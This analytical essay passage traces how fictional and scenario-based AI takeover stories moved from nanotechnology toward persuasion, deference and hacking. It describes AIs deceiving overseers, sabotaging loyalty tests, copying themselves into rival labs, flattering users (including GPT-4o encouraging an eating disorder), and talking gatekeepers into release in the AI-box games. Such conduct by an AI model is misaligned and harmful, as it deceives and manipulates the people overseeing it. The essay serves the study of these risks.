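Positional assembly has also advanced, though far more modestly. CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa, scatters tall molecules over a surface and lowers a flat silicon chip onto them, so that each molecule can serve as a tool in place of the single sharp tip of a conventional scanning tunneling microscope. Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025), in *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*, used this method to pull single hydrogen atoms off the chip.

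By May 2026 the company could also place atoms. In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) placed pairs of carbon atoms at chosen sites on silicon, succeeding in 184 of 197 attempts, and arranged nine pairs in an X. They also built four-atom chains by adding carbon to carbon already on the surface, and the hardest step worked 84% of the time. Freitas and Merkle are among the co-authors.

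A companion paper, *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues, 2026), shows that small changes to the surface or the tool can change the result. On silicon without the layer of hydrogen, the same tool left its carbon behind only about 54% of the time, and in many of the other attempts it tore out a silicon atom instead. The researchers then replaced the tool's one germanium atom with carbon and shortened its legs, and the new version removed silicon in all 163 attempts.

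Researchers can now place carbon atoms where they want them. But Cowie and colleagues did it on silicon rather than diamond, at four degrees above absolute zero, with a fresh molecule for every pair of atoms, and their X contains 18 carbon atoms. Nothing in these experiments copies itself or could run outside a laboratory. Diamondoid replicators remain about as speculative as they were when Yudkowsky wrote about them, and authors who would rather not defend them still have good reason to leave them out.

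Even Drexler, who made the original nanotechnology proposal and still believes in it, sometimes moves away from the disputed physics. In *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies*, he says that AI-driven protein engineering has opened a path to molecular machinery. He then says that readers can largely set this aside when thinking about AI policy, because the other things AI could do in the physical world are enough for most of his argument. This is close to the advice from 2013.

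### The reasons authors give

In *Why did you pick this setup?*, a page on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares say they set the Sable story as early as possible because a story set close to the present is easier to write. They say they are uncertain whether anything like it will happen soon. A later setting would have needed more invented details, each of which would make the story less plausible and distract from the point. They expect the real future to be full of strange events that would look absurd in fiction, much as modern life would have looked to someone in 1925, so they describe their version as "more plausible, and thus less realistic".

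This explanation is good evidence that authors fit their stories to what readers will accept, but weaker evidence that they were avoiding disputed physics, because it doesn't mention nanotechnology.

The AI in the book no longer starts with nanotechnology, but Yudkowsky has hardly given up on it. One reader praised the book because he had dropped his long-standing focus on exotic nanotechnology as a main threat. That is half right at most, since Sable's story still ends with a superintelligence's technology. According to the book's *Resources for Chapter 6*, that chapter answers the objection that the authors are imagining impossible science-fiction technology. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, a page on the book's website, argues that scientists have often predicted inventions decades or centuries before anyone could build them.

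Writers can also answer the critics by changing the kind of nanotechnology. In a story from Asimov Press, an AI narrator sets out to build microscopic machines, which it admits are far beyond what the field can do. It starts from proteins because they have been evolving for billions of years.

### Why leaving out nanotechnology makes people matter more

In Yudkowsky's stories, nanotechnology kills everyone, but it also lets the AI do without people. He has explained that an ordinary pandemic isn't a good substitute because an AI that killed the people who run its power stations and make its chips would soon stop running too. It needs its own manufacturing first, which nanomachines could provide within days. An author who leaves them out has to find another way to keep the computers running, and the other ways are slow. Robots are made in factories, factories need mines and ships, and humans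 have to build the first ones, so the AI needs a great deal of human cooperation for some years.

This is the best reason to think that doubts about physics led to stories about persuasion. *AI 2027* includes generals and officials partly because someone has to approve the production of a million robots a month.

But an AI can get cooperation in other ways. *Stuxnet, not Skynet* (2023) tries to answer sceptics who couldn't see how a computer program might end the human race. It rejects nanotechnology as firmly as the 2013 writer did, dismissing "magical" technologies, including the plan to pay humans to mix proteins, and proposes drones, cyberweapons, bioweapons and robots instead. The title refers to the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges while technicians saw normal readings. The author expects humanity's defeat to be boring, like most lopsided wars.

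In the post's main scenario, an AI advises the company that runs it, and the company keeps this secret to stay ahead of its competitors, which the AI might not have to suggest. The AI hacks into rival laboratories and installs copies of itself in their best systems. It then persuades one laboratory to let it build helpful robots, which are so profitable that many people support the plan. Within a few years the great powers all depend on such robots, perhaps because the AI has engineered a war that puts anyone who automates slowly at a disadvantage. The author thinks automating the economy is the hard part, and killing people afterwards is fairly easy.

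Persuasion appears in this plot where one would expect, at the point where the AI needs factories. But the takeover would probably still happen without it. The robots make money, so someone would likely build them anyway, and the AI hacks into the rival laboratories unless their AIs agree to join it. The author avoided exotic physics as carefully as Kokotajlo and colleagues did, and wrote a story that depends mostly on hacking and profit.

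Someone who took part in an online discussion with Yudkowsky wanted a more credible scenario than nanotechnology and described a blunter one. The AI starts a pandemic and releases a medicine that holds the disease off but doesn't cure it, then uses the medicine to force a small group of survivors to maintain its hardware. Fewer than ten people had heard this version, but they seemed to find it more convincing and less like science fiction than nanotechnology.

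Nanotechnology may also have dropped out because authors started to imagine weaker AIs. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has argued that by the time an AI can design nanotechnology mostly by thinking, weaker AIs will already have made humans obsolete, so whether an AI can do this is mostly unimportant. He still gave perhaps a 40% chance of success to 10,000 of the best scientists and engineers with a billion years to think, limited computing power and almost no experiments. Authors who agree with him could drop nanotechnology without changing their minds about the physics. They would only have to expect the dangerous period to begin earlier, with AIs that still need people.

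A superintelligence also doesn't have to choose a plan that sceptical readers would believe. If fast nanotechnology or repurposed algae would work, an AI that could build them would stop needing people much sooner, and with less warning, than one that had to wait for robots. Leaving these technologies out makes a story easier to defend, but it isn't evidence that a takeover would be slow.

Authors who want their stories to be believed may also limit how persuasive they make an AI, as in the "Superpersuasion" note in *AI 2027*. This caution is a reason to write an AI that persuades like a good lobbyist rather than one that can talk anyone into anything, but it isn't a reason to choose persuasion over hacking.

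The dates don't fit this explanation very well either. Jones published his book in 2004 and the LessWrong post followed in 2013, yet Yudkowsky was still writing about diamondoid bacteria in 2022. If criticism of the physics was enough to change the stories, it took about twenty years. Critics could always say that an AI would do better to make friends and rig elections, but in 2013 that probably also sounded like science fiction.

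## The view that chat assistants made AI influence visible

Takeover stories may have changed because chat assistants let writers see a machine influencing people. In 2013, someone who said that an AI would do better to befriend people than to build nanobots had no convincing example to point to. By 2025, hundreds of millions of people were talking to an AI every week, and some had grown very fond of it.

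In the older stories, the AI had little contact with people or had to hide what it was. Yudkowsky's AI works through emails and one unwitting stranger, and Clippy has to pose as a human because nobody would knowingly deal with it. A chat assistant has neither problem, since people come to it and tell it what is on their minds.

ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the end of March 2025, a few days before *AI 2027* came out, and 800 million that October, according to Digital Watch's *ChatGPT reaches 800 million weekly users as OpenAI's value hits $500 billion*. In September 2026 OpenAI reported more than 1.2 billion, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026). Google's Gemini app had 650 million monthly users in October 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google's Gemini AI app passes 1 billion monthly active users* (2026). Google announced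 in *More than 1 billion people are using the Gemini app every month* (August 2026) that the app had passed 1 billion monthly users and that 63% of its users now talk to it aloud.

These figures measure reach, not influence. Someone who asks how long to boil an egg counts as much as someone who asks whether to leave a marriage. To see whether assistants affect what people think, we have to look at what the assistants say and what happens afterwards.

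### How training on approval produces flattery

Sycophancy probably did more than anything else to make people notice that assistants could influence them. It follows fairly naturally from how companies train these models. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company starts with a model that has learned to predict text and trains it on examples of good answers. The company then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, a set of reward signals rates them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. The signals cover things such as whether an answer is correct and safe and whether users like it.

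Training a model on people's ratings can make it flatter users even if nobody intends that. If people rate an answer slightly higher when it agrees with them, the model will tend to learn that preference along with the ones the company cares about. The problem is worst when raters can't tell which answer is right, because they may then score a pleasant mistake above an unwelcome truth. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophantic models as exploiting quirks in human evaluators to make answers look better without improving them.

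Sharma, Tong and colleagues tested this in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), one of the best-known early studies. They examined five assistants, all now long obsolete. In one test, a user said an answer didn't seem right and asked whether the assistant was sure. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of the questions. The researchers also looked at the human ratings that companies use in training and found that people were more likely to prefer an answer if it matched their own views. People sometimes even preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one.

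That study showed that models give way to users, but it didn't measure how this affects the users. Cheng, Lee and colleagues measured that effect in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025). They first compared how 11 models and humans responded to descriptions of people's actions. The models endorsed the actions about 50% more often than humans did, including actions that involved deceiving or manipulating someone.

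They then ran two experiments with 1,604 participants. In one, people discussed a conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic model or one less inclined to take their side. Those who talked to the sycophantic model were more convinced afterward that they had been right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers higher, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

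This is good evidence that flattery affects judgement, because the researchers assigned people to the models at random. But they measured intentions soon after a conversation, and we don't know how many participants later refused to apologise. The finding about trust probably matters more for takeover stories. If people prefer the adviser that makes their judgement worse, a company that tries to satisfy its customers will have some trouble removing the flattery.

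Reliance takes longer to study. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues ran trials with 3,532 people for *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), adjusting a model's inner workings to make it more or less relationship-seeking. Over four weeks, people enjoyed the relationship-seeking versions less and less, but they showed growing signs of attachment and became more interested in having an AI companion in future. A month of regular conversation brought no clear benefit to their mental or social health.

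### The flattering update to GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI accidentally made ChatGPT, a very popular assistant, flatter people too much. The cause was an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model, released over 24 and 25 April. The new version praised users to please them, but OpenAI says it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a DeepLearning.AI article on the episode, ChatGPT wrote affirmations celebrating hunger when a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for them.

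By Sunday the company could see something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day.

In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had put too much weight on short-term feedback. A few days later it published a longer account, which said that the update had added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked useful by itself, together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The model's memory of earlier conversations seems to have made the sycophancy worse in some cases.

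OpenAI's tests didn't catch the problem partly because the flattery appealed to users. The small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but none of the tests that could decide a launch measured sycophancy, so OpenAI relied on the quantitative results and launched the model. It later called this the wrong decision. OpenAI also said people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it hadn't seen as much even a year earlier.

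The update lasted only a few days, and its withdrawal met little resistance. But when OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT altogether, users protested so strongly that the company gave it back to paying subscribers within days. Many of them posted under the hashtag #keep4o. Huiqian Lai analysed 1,482 of these posts in a 2026 paper whose title begins with a user's plea, *"Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human"*. Some of the protesters had built their work around GPT-4o, while others thought of it as a companion. Lai found that taking away users' choice of model helped turn private disappointment into a protest about their rights.

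In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good the following month. Only about 0.1% of users were still choosing it each day, but that could easily have been several hundred thousand people. They campaigned again to keep it, but this time OpenAI went ahead.

GPT-4o's defenders seem to have become attached to it through ordinary use, helped by training that rewarded whatever people liked. It had no known plan to recruit them, which suggests that an AI might not need great cunning to get humans on its side. Takeover stories often include a moment when people could still switch the AI off, and it now seems quite likely that some people would object for reasons of their own.

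But we shouldn't overstate the importance of the campaigns. The protesters were customers asking OpenAI to keep offering a product it could still sell, which cost the company little. They kept it available for six more months, but then they lost. Nobody was asking them to accept a serious danger for the sake of the model, and most of them presumably didn't think there was one. A government that believed an AI was plotting against it would have stronger reasons to ignore such protests than OpenAI did.

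### Why flattery isn't yet persuasion of the kind the stories need

A sycophantic model follows the user's opinion and doesn't need to change it. Suppose a general wants to give an AI control of some weapons, a colleague thinks this is insane, and both ask the AI for advice. A sycophantic model will tell each of them that they have seen something others have missed. Both will leave more confident, but the AI will be no closer to controlling the weapons. To gain control, it would have to change the colleague's mind, which means telling them something they don't want to hear.

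If a worried safety researcher asks a sycophantic model whether its developers should shut it down, the model may well agree, even though its own survival is at stake. The same habit would probably undermine Agent-4's plans in *AI 2027*.

Flattery can still change what happens. Cheng and colleagues found that it made people surer of themselves, and someone who is only considering a bad idea may act on it after enough encouragement. If most of the people in charge already lean towards trusting the AI, agreeing with them will push them further that way. But flattery reinforces the views people already hold. Across a whole population, it would probably produce many stubborn people who disagree with each other, which would do little to help an AI carry out a plan.

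A plotting AI could use the trust that flattery earns. In AI 2027, Agent-5 uses the Oversight Committee's trust to gain more autonomy, which requires it to pursue a goal across many conversations. GPT-4o was good at pleasing people, but there is no sign that it was gaining their trust for a later purpose. Experiments on whether AI can deliberately change people's minds are better evidence on this point than examples of flattery.

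### What authors have said about the link

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, comes close to making this argument in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). He cites "AI girlfriends" and "AI psychosis", an informal name for delusions that seem to develop or worsen through chatbot conversations. These suggest to him that even present models can have a powerful psychological influence. He thinks a much stronger model that was part of people's daily lives for months or years could essentially brainwash many people, perhaps most, into any ideology.

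This is the inference one would expect if chat assistants had made AI influence easier to imagine. But Amodei makes it in a section about humans using AI to seize power. The AI in that passage works for an unscrupulous leader who wants loyal subjects, and its own goals play no role. He also acknowledges that AI companies could do the same to their own users.

Amodei says much less about persuasion when he discusses AIs that act against everyone's wishes. To the objection that they have no bodies, he answers that they could take over self-driving cars or build robots. He adds that people already do many things on behalf of someone they have never met. In a footnote he says that AIs could "manipulate (or simply pay)" large numbers of people to act for them. This closely resembles Yudkowsky's "bribes/persuades", and Amodei gives it about as much attention as Yudkowsky did. Sycophancy appears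 in this section only in a list of misbehaviours that show how hard models are to control.

Later, Amodei imagines harm that could happen without a plot or a dictator. Ordinary business incentives might lead to people becoming addicted to talking with AI, or letting one tell them what to do and say all day. He also wonders whether an AI could found a religion and convert millions. He connects these worries to AI psychosis and romantic relationships with chatbots, so present-day assistants clearly shaped how he thinks about influence, although none of these scenarios is a takeover story.

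Nate Soares, who co-wrote the Sable story, also drew a warning from chatbots in a September 2025 interview with the *Guardian*. He discussed Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself after months of conversations with ChatGPT, and pointed out that the developers had never intended their AI to behave as it did. Soares sees the case as evidence that companies can't reliably choose what their models do, which he thinks will become far more dangerous as the models get smarter. The takeover in the Sable story still relies on hacking and a pandemic, so an author can apparently pay close attention to what chatbots do to people without making persuasion central to the plot.

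### Whether the timing fits

The GPT-4o episode can't have shaped *AI 2027*, which appeared about three weeks earlier. The campaigns to save the model and Amodei's essay came later still. They could have influenced Steven Veld's scenario of January 2026, but its persuasion consists mostly of letters to heads of government and fake accounts that stir up hostility online. Clippy was already using fake accounts this way in 2022, before ChatGPT existed.

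Kokotajlo and his co-authors plainly knew about earlier experience with assistants, and it could have influenced them. *AI 2027* mentions Sydney, the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that alarmed users in early 2023. Its fictional models are sycophantic almost from the start. Agent-3 tells white lies to flatter people. If someone asks about politics, it gives the typical opinion of news outlets and educated elites, unless it knows that the person holds a different view, in which case it endorses that view. These details could all have come from research like that of Sharma and colleagues, published about a year and a half earlier.

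Sycophancy matters in the scenario mostly because it hides the models' real goals. OpenBrain trains its models to be honest, and they seem to lie less as training goes on, but researchers can't tell whether a model has become more honest or better at lying, because the training rewards whatever looks good to the people checking. When staff ask Agent-3 about the AI race, it gives a measured answer that reassures them, and they miss a chance to learn how far its goals have drifted. Agent-3 wants to look good, and Agent-4 later does so as part of a plan, so Kokotajlo and colleagues treat flattery and scheming as two results of the same kind of training.

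Chat assistants did inspire that part of the plot, which explains why the AI deceives its makers. They don't explain why the AI then takes over through a committee and the armed forces. If assistants had inspired the takeover too, we would expect the AI to win over the public, since the public uses them. The scenario does include some public affection for AI, with 10% of Americans, mostly young, considering an AI a close friend by July 2027.

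These friendships don't affect the story's events. In the same month, only 25% of Americans approve of OpenBrain and 60% disapprove, and by October many legislators say that stopping AI is their top priority. No devoted users defend Agent-4 when the Oversight Committee votes on it. The government presses on even though it knows how unpopular AI is. The President worries that the AIs might be like the people who flatter him and later betray him, a reasonable worry that he could have formed from his experience of politicians alone.

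Kokotajlo was also writing about persuasion before ChatGPT existed, so he can't have got the idea from watching people use it. In *Persuasion Tools* (2020), he asked whether AI built to influence people could cause something like a takeover before anyone had created AGI. The tabletop exercises behind *AI 2027* may have influenced its plot more directly, because an AI in a game with companies and governments naturally spends its time trying to convince them.

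Chat assistants probably had a larger effect on readers. In 2013, a story in which officials talk to a computer for hours a day would have needed a lot of explanation. By April 2025, most readers had talked to one and could imagine that a better one might be hard to resist. This would have made persuasion easier for authors to use, even if it didn't give them the idea.

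## The view that AI already advises companies and governments

In the older takeover stories, an AI usually has to escape from a computer that other people control before it can do much. But if a defence ministry has installed the AI on its own network, given it the files and asked it what to do next, it doesn't need to escape. It still lacks authority, but the people who consult it every day could give it some.

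On this view, writers only had to extend a process that had already begun. An AI gives useful advice and builds a record of being right, so people bring it more questions and let it handle some tasks without asking first. It starts to choose what they read, because an official with 500 pages to read will want a summary. After a few years, so much work depends on the AI that removing it would be slow and expensive. Each step is reasonable for the person taking it, and none requires the AI to have goals of its own, so a misaligned AI would mostly have to avoid disrupting the process.

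*Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review of research on how language models persuade and deceive, suggested that people who often talk to models as assistants or colleagues might come to trust them, seek their advice and defer to them.

### Who consults AI, and who signs off

Companies seldom publish what their executives ask an AI, so most of the evidence of AI advice comes from governments. In August 2025 the General Services Administration, which buys software for US federal agencies, agreed with OpenAI to offer them ChatGPT for a dollar per agency for a year. Anthropic offered its model Claude at the same price, and Google soon offered Gemini for less. By themselves, these agreements only give civil servants a chat assistant. It can draft a memo or summarise a regulation, but a person still has to send the memo and take responsibility for it.

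Politicians use the same tools. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said that month that he often asked AI for a second opinion, and some Swedes complained that they hadn't voted for ChatGPT. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* collects other cases, including legislative staff who use assistants to summarise bills and prepare for debates, and a US general who said that he and "Chat" had become close. A reader of that essay added a British case, in which police who wanted to keep Israeli fans away from a football match cited an earlier visit by the team that an AI had invented. The local police chief resigned. The AI had supplied false information without trying to persuade anyone, and people with the authority to act on it failed to check.

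Use in the US military is heavier but uneven. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes an official who won't see staff unless they have run their work through AI at least once. Another official said he could do in 20 minutes at home what took four hours on government systems. The Pentagon's unclassified chat platform, GenAI.mil, didn't let him build agents (AIs that carry out tasks by themselves) or use the AI in his inbox. Without access to an official's email, an AI is far from controlling what the official sees.

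### Maven and the school in Minab

AI has a more serious role in the Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir builds and the US military uses to find and strike targets. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington, gives one of the fullest public descriptions of the system in *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*

Maven gathers drone video, satellite images, radar and other intelligence on one map. Image-recognition models mark possible targets with yellow boxes, and analysts are responsible for checking these labels. A user can then select a target, and an algorithm proposes and ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could strike it, based on distance, fuel and time. The user picks one and orders the strike. Language models, including Claude until 2026, let analysts ask questions in ordinary English and can suggest what to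 do next.

So a human signs off, at least formally, but Maven affects which places the human considers and which options come first. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a US Army corps using Maven matched the performance of a famously efficient targeting cell from the Iraq war. The corps used about 20 people, while the earlier cell had more than 2,000. With so few people handling as many targets, each person presumably has less time to doubt any one of them.

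The United States used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. That is about one target every minute and a half, although the military could have reviewed many of them beforehand. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the total had reached 13,000 within a month. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that such systems mainly generate as many valuable targets as possible. They don't address whether hitting more targets will win the war, and he thinks leaders have confused the two. Advice like this can greatly influence a decision if it tells people what to strike so well that they stop asking whether the strikes will help win the war.

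On the first day, missiles hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN fact-finding mission attributed the strike to the United States and reported 157 deaths, including 123 children, though other counts differ. People still dispute the AI's role. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation. Bloomberg's sources said that military records still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility, that Maven recommended attacking it, and that some staff at Central Command, which ran the campaign, trusted Maven's recommendations too much.

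Other sources blame people. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* attributes the strike to outdated information, which would have given human reviewers little reason to doubt that the target was military. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* relays a report that an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but that investigators found the note had been lost between unconnected systems. David Petraeus, a retired general, believes a human made the final decision. The Pentagon had not published its own findings by late October.

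Accounts also differ on how much Claude contributed. The Decoder says that Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, while Defense One (2026) stresses that Claude is only one part of a larger system.

These accounts are partly compatible, since a human can make the final decision and still base it on the software's recommendation. If Bloomberg's sources are right, Minab is a case of people deferring to software with terrible results. If the old records would have misled a careful human just as easily, it is little evidence about AI advice. In neither case did the AI have the goal of hitting a school or try to persuade anyone to do it.

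Central Command responded by tightening its procedures and using more AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). This may well be sensible, since software could compare old and new satellite photographs faster than people can. It also shows that an institution can respond to a disaster involving AI advice by using AI more.

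### How hard it was to remove Claude

A contract dispute in early 2026 also tested how hard it is for the Pentagon to withdraw an AI once people rely on it. Anthropic's Claude was the first leading model on the Pentagon's classified networks, and the company refused to drop contract terms that barred its use for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026) quoted a senior official as saying that it would be "an enormous pain in the ass to disentangle". The Pentagon later declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which required contractors to remove Claude from their Pentagon work.

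Many users didn't want to replace Claude. Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026) describes staff who delayed the switch because they were still building automated work around Claude. People went back to doing some tasks in Microsoft Excel. One contractor's chief executive said that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. The technology chief at one federal agency planned to stall, betting that the government and Anthropic would settle first. Palantir had used Claude's coding tool to build parts of Maven, and a source said the company would have to rebuild some of the software.

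Even so, the government got rid of Claude fairly quickly. In September Emil Michael, the Pentagon official in charge of the change, told Vincent and other reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved, and that Maven had moved months earlier. He said Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT. 정 (2026), in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, relays a BBC report that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude by early October. This was about two months later than planned, because Claude was in so many systems. Toh and Mullins (2026), in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*, still thought it unclear whether the military had found an adequate replacement.

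This is some evidence against the idea that people can't remove an AI once they depend on it. The government removed Claude, which many of its users preferred, in about eight months and during a war. But it replaced Claude with other AIs and never tried to do without AI. Michael's main lesson was that the Pentagon should never again rely on a single model. That would help against one treacherous AI if the others were honest, but not if they were all working together. Claude's users also defended it without any known encouragement from Claude. An AI in the position of Agent-5 in *AI 2027* would have been advising both the officials who wanted to remove it and the staff who were delaying its removal.

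Most of this happened after *AI 2027* came out in April 2025. The Pentagon had started Project Maven in 2017, and Palantir had announced in November 2024 that it would bring Claude to classified networks, so Kokotajlo and his co-authors could roughly foresee the trend. But the cheap subscriptions for civil servants and the war with Iran came later. If writers had waited for officials to rely on AI before putting it in their plots, the best-known story would have appeared later. The view better predicts whom the AI persuades, since generals and Cabinet officials matter far more in *AI 2027* than ordinary users do.

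### A company chief who doesn't need a coup

Alex Kastner, a mathematician who contributes to the AI Futures Project, has said directly why he chose persuasion over force in his October 2025 story for the group, *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*. The villain is a human, the chief executive of OpenBrain, the fictional company from *AI 2027*, who fears that the government will push him aside. He already discusses company policy with Agent-3, and he has access to a version that never refuses a request and keeps no logs. With its help, he works out how to train the company's next AIs to be secretly loyal to him. He pretends to be investigating spies, and a few submissive employees give him the access he needs.

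From then on, his AIs gain power for him largely by giving advice. Agent-4 exaggerates the risks of plotting to scare other members of the Oversight Committee out of trying it themselves. By late 2028 anyone ambitious has handed some of their decisions to Agent-5. It writes speeches and suggests social media posts for everyone, but it gives the chief executive and his allies better ones and subtly sabotages his rivals at important moments. It also promotes flattering stories about him online. A politician close to him wins the presidency and makes him a special adviser. The chief executive then gradually replaces the other advisers with people loyal to him, leaving the President with a title but no real power.

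The story also includes some hacking. Agent-5 can break into the tests that rival companies use to check its loyalty, and it hides flaws in the software of autonomous weapons. The chief executive could probably use those flaws to stage a military coup, but he doesn't bother.

An earlier draft of Kastner's story had a military coup. He explained in a comment that he replaced it with "gradual political ascension via persuasion" because an AI able to control robots well enough to defeat the human military could probably manage something less heavy-handed. He adds in a footnote to the story that even with a superintelligence, a coup might cause a lot of unnecessary turmoil and resistance.

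Kastner asked what a very capable plotter would prefer, and he concluded that it would avoid a fight it didn't need. That reason has nothing to do with disputed physics or with chatbots. The plan fits the view that AI already advises institutions, because it works only if nearly everyone takes Agent-5's advice. But Agent-5 obeys a human, so the story is evidence about how an author chose a plot, not about what a misaligned AI would do. The human's motives could easily differ from the AI's. An ambitious man may enjoy being popular and has to live in the country afterwards, while an AI that expects to manage without people has less reason to care whether they resent it.

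Some readers doubted that slanted news and small acts of sabotage could achieve so much. Kastner replied that he had imagined an AI with superhuman political skill. He tentatively thought the skill of the best human politicians might be enough if the AI also knew what everyone wanted and could coordinate its influence over all of them. The chief executive also starts out powerful. The AI's advantage comes mostly from advising everyone, and relatively little from eloquence.

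### Persuasion or deference

A commenter on *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* thought the essay had the wrong title. The danger it described was mostly that people would be tempted to defer to a very competent AI on every question of strategy, and the commenter thought this hardly depended on how persuasive the AI was.

Suppose an official who runs a national electricity grid asks an AI about ten decisions. The first nine times, the advice is good, and the official learns to act on it quickly. For example, the AI spots a failing transformer and finds a cheaper supplier. The tenth time, the AI recommends moving the grid's emergency controls to a system that it runs, and the official quickly approves this too.

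Nine successes in a row are good evidence that the AI is competent, since an adviser who was right only half the time would achieve this about once in 500 attempts. But the successes are almost no evidence that it is loyal, because a disloyal adviser waiting for the tenth decision would also give good advice on the first nine. If the official began by thinking there was a 5% chance that a competent AI was disloyal, she should still think so.

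The AI may need little skill at persuasion to get the tenth approval. A dull two-line memo would do, and the commenter's word, "deference", describes the official's mistake well. But suppose the AI also leaves out an engineer's warning and presents the best objection in its weakest form. It is then changing what she believes by choosing what she sees. According to a footnote in the essay, persuasion often involves no explicit lying, only highlighting some evidence and ignoring the rest. This is a good reply, since selective communication is an ordinary way to persuade people. Deference makes it much easier, because an official who trusts the AI to summarise her reading won't notice what is missing.

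The tenth recommendation could also be an honest mistake, in which case people would be deferring to an AI that wasn't plotting anything. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has described a similar scenario on a larger scale, in which "the models kind of accidentally take over the world" (The Washington Times, 2025). Society comes to rely on AIs it can't understand and drifts in a strange direction, though nobody means any harm.

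The choice of word affects what people would do about the problem. Making the AI less eloquent wouldn't have protected the grid, but requiring someone else to read the engineer's original report might have. A second AI could also help, but according to the essay it would have to be willing to expose the first and in a position to notice the omission.

The commenter also pointed out that governments already have biased human advisers, since experts often exaggerate threats in their own field, and that democracies have survived them. The author replied that a human adviser has trouble influencing many decision-makers at once, and that officials have so far mostly judged for themselves whether the adviser is right. An AI might be adviser and executive assistant to all of them, and might summarise the documents they would use to check its advice. The commenter accepted that the temptation to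 defer to AIs as capable as Agent-4 or Agent-5 would probably be strong, but still didn't want to call it persuasion.

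## The view that the shift is smaller than it looks

Eliezer Yudkowsky's best-known takeover stories involve proteins and diamondoid bacteria, but in 2002 he tried to show that an AI could escape using only typed words. If persuasion was already prominent then, the shift may mostly be in which takeover stories people remember.

### Talking a gatekeeper into release

Yudkowsky kept meeting people who thought they could make AI safe by sealing it in a box, meaning an isolated computer where it could talk only to its programmers until they were sure of it. He replied that a mind much smarter than theirs would persuade them to let it out. They said they could just say no. So he offered to play the AI himself in a private online chat lasting at least two hours. The other player, the gatekeeper, would have sole power to release the AI and would win $10 by refusing.

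Yudkowsky played the AI-box game twice in 2002, against Nathan Russell in March and David McFadzean in July, when the stake was $20. Both men let him out.

After the second game, Yudkowsky wrote down rules that isolate persuasion fairly well. The AI player can't offer real money or trick the gatekeeper into typing the words that release it. Getting the gatekeeper to accept blueprints for a nanotechnology factory doesn't count as a win either, although a real AI could use one to escape. The gatekeeper has to keep talking but can be as stubborn or illogical as they like. Neither player may reveal what the other said, because Yudkowsky expected anyone who read the winning argument to decide that it wouldn't have worked on them.

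Because of this secrecy, outsiders can't tell whether the same approach would work on someone else, or whether it relied on a gatekeeper willing to play along with the fiction. Yudkowsky has said only that he used no special trick and "just did it the hard way".

Yudkowsky's later results were also worse. *Shut Up and Do the Impossible!* (2008) describes three more games against people who had offered thousands of dollars. He won the first, lost the next two and then stopped because he didn't like the person he became when he was losing. He had won three of five games in total, and he calls such results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

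The gatekeepers weren't typical people either. The first two had taken part in arguments about superintelligence and couldn't imagine how a superintelligence would persuade them, while the other three seemed to Yudkowsky merely curious. People who find the subject fascinating may be unusually easy to draw into a long conversation about it. A company would presumably choose its guards more carefully, but they would face something far more capable than Yudkowsky.

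Other people's games have the same problems. *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)* reports that Tuxedage won once as the gatekeeper and once as the AI. To find out whether the win as the AI was luck, Tuxedage accepted two more challenges from the highest bidders and lost both, according to *AI Box Experiment Update #3*. At least one gatekeeper has published an account of losing, *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*.

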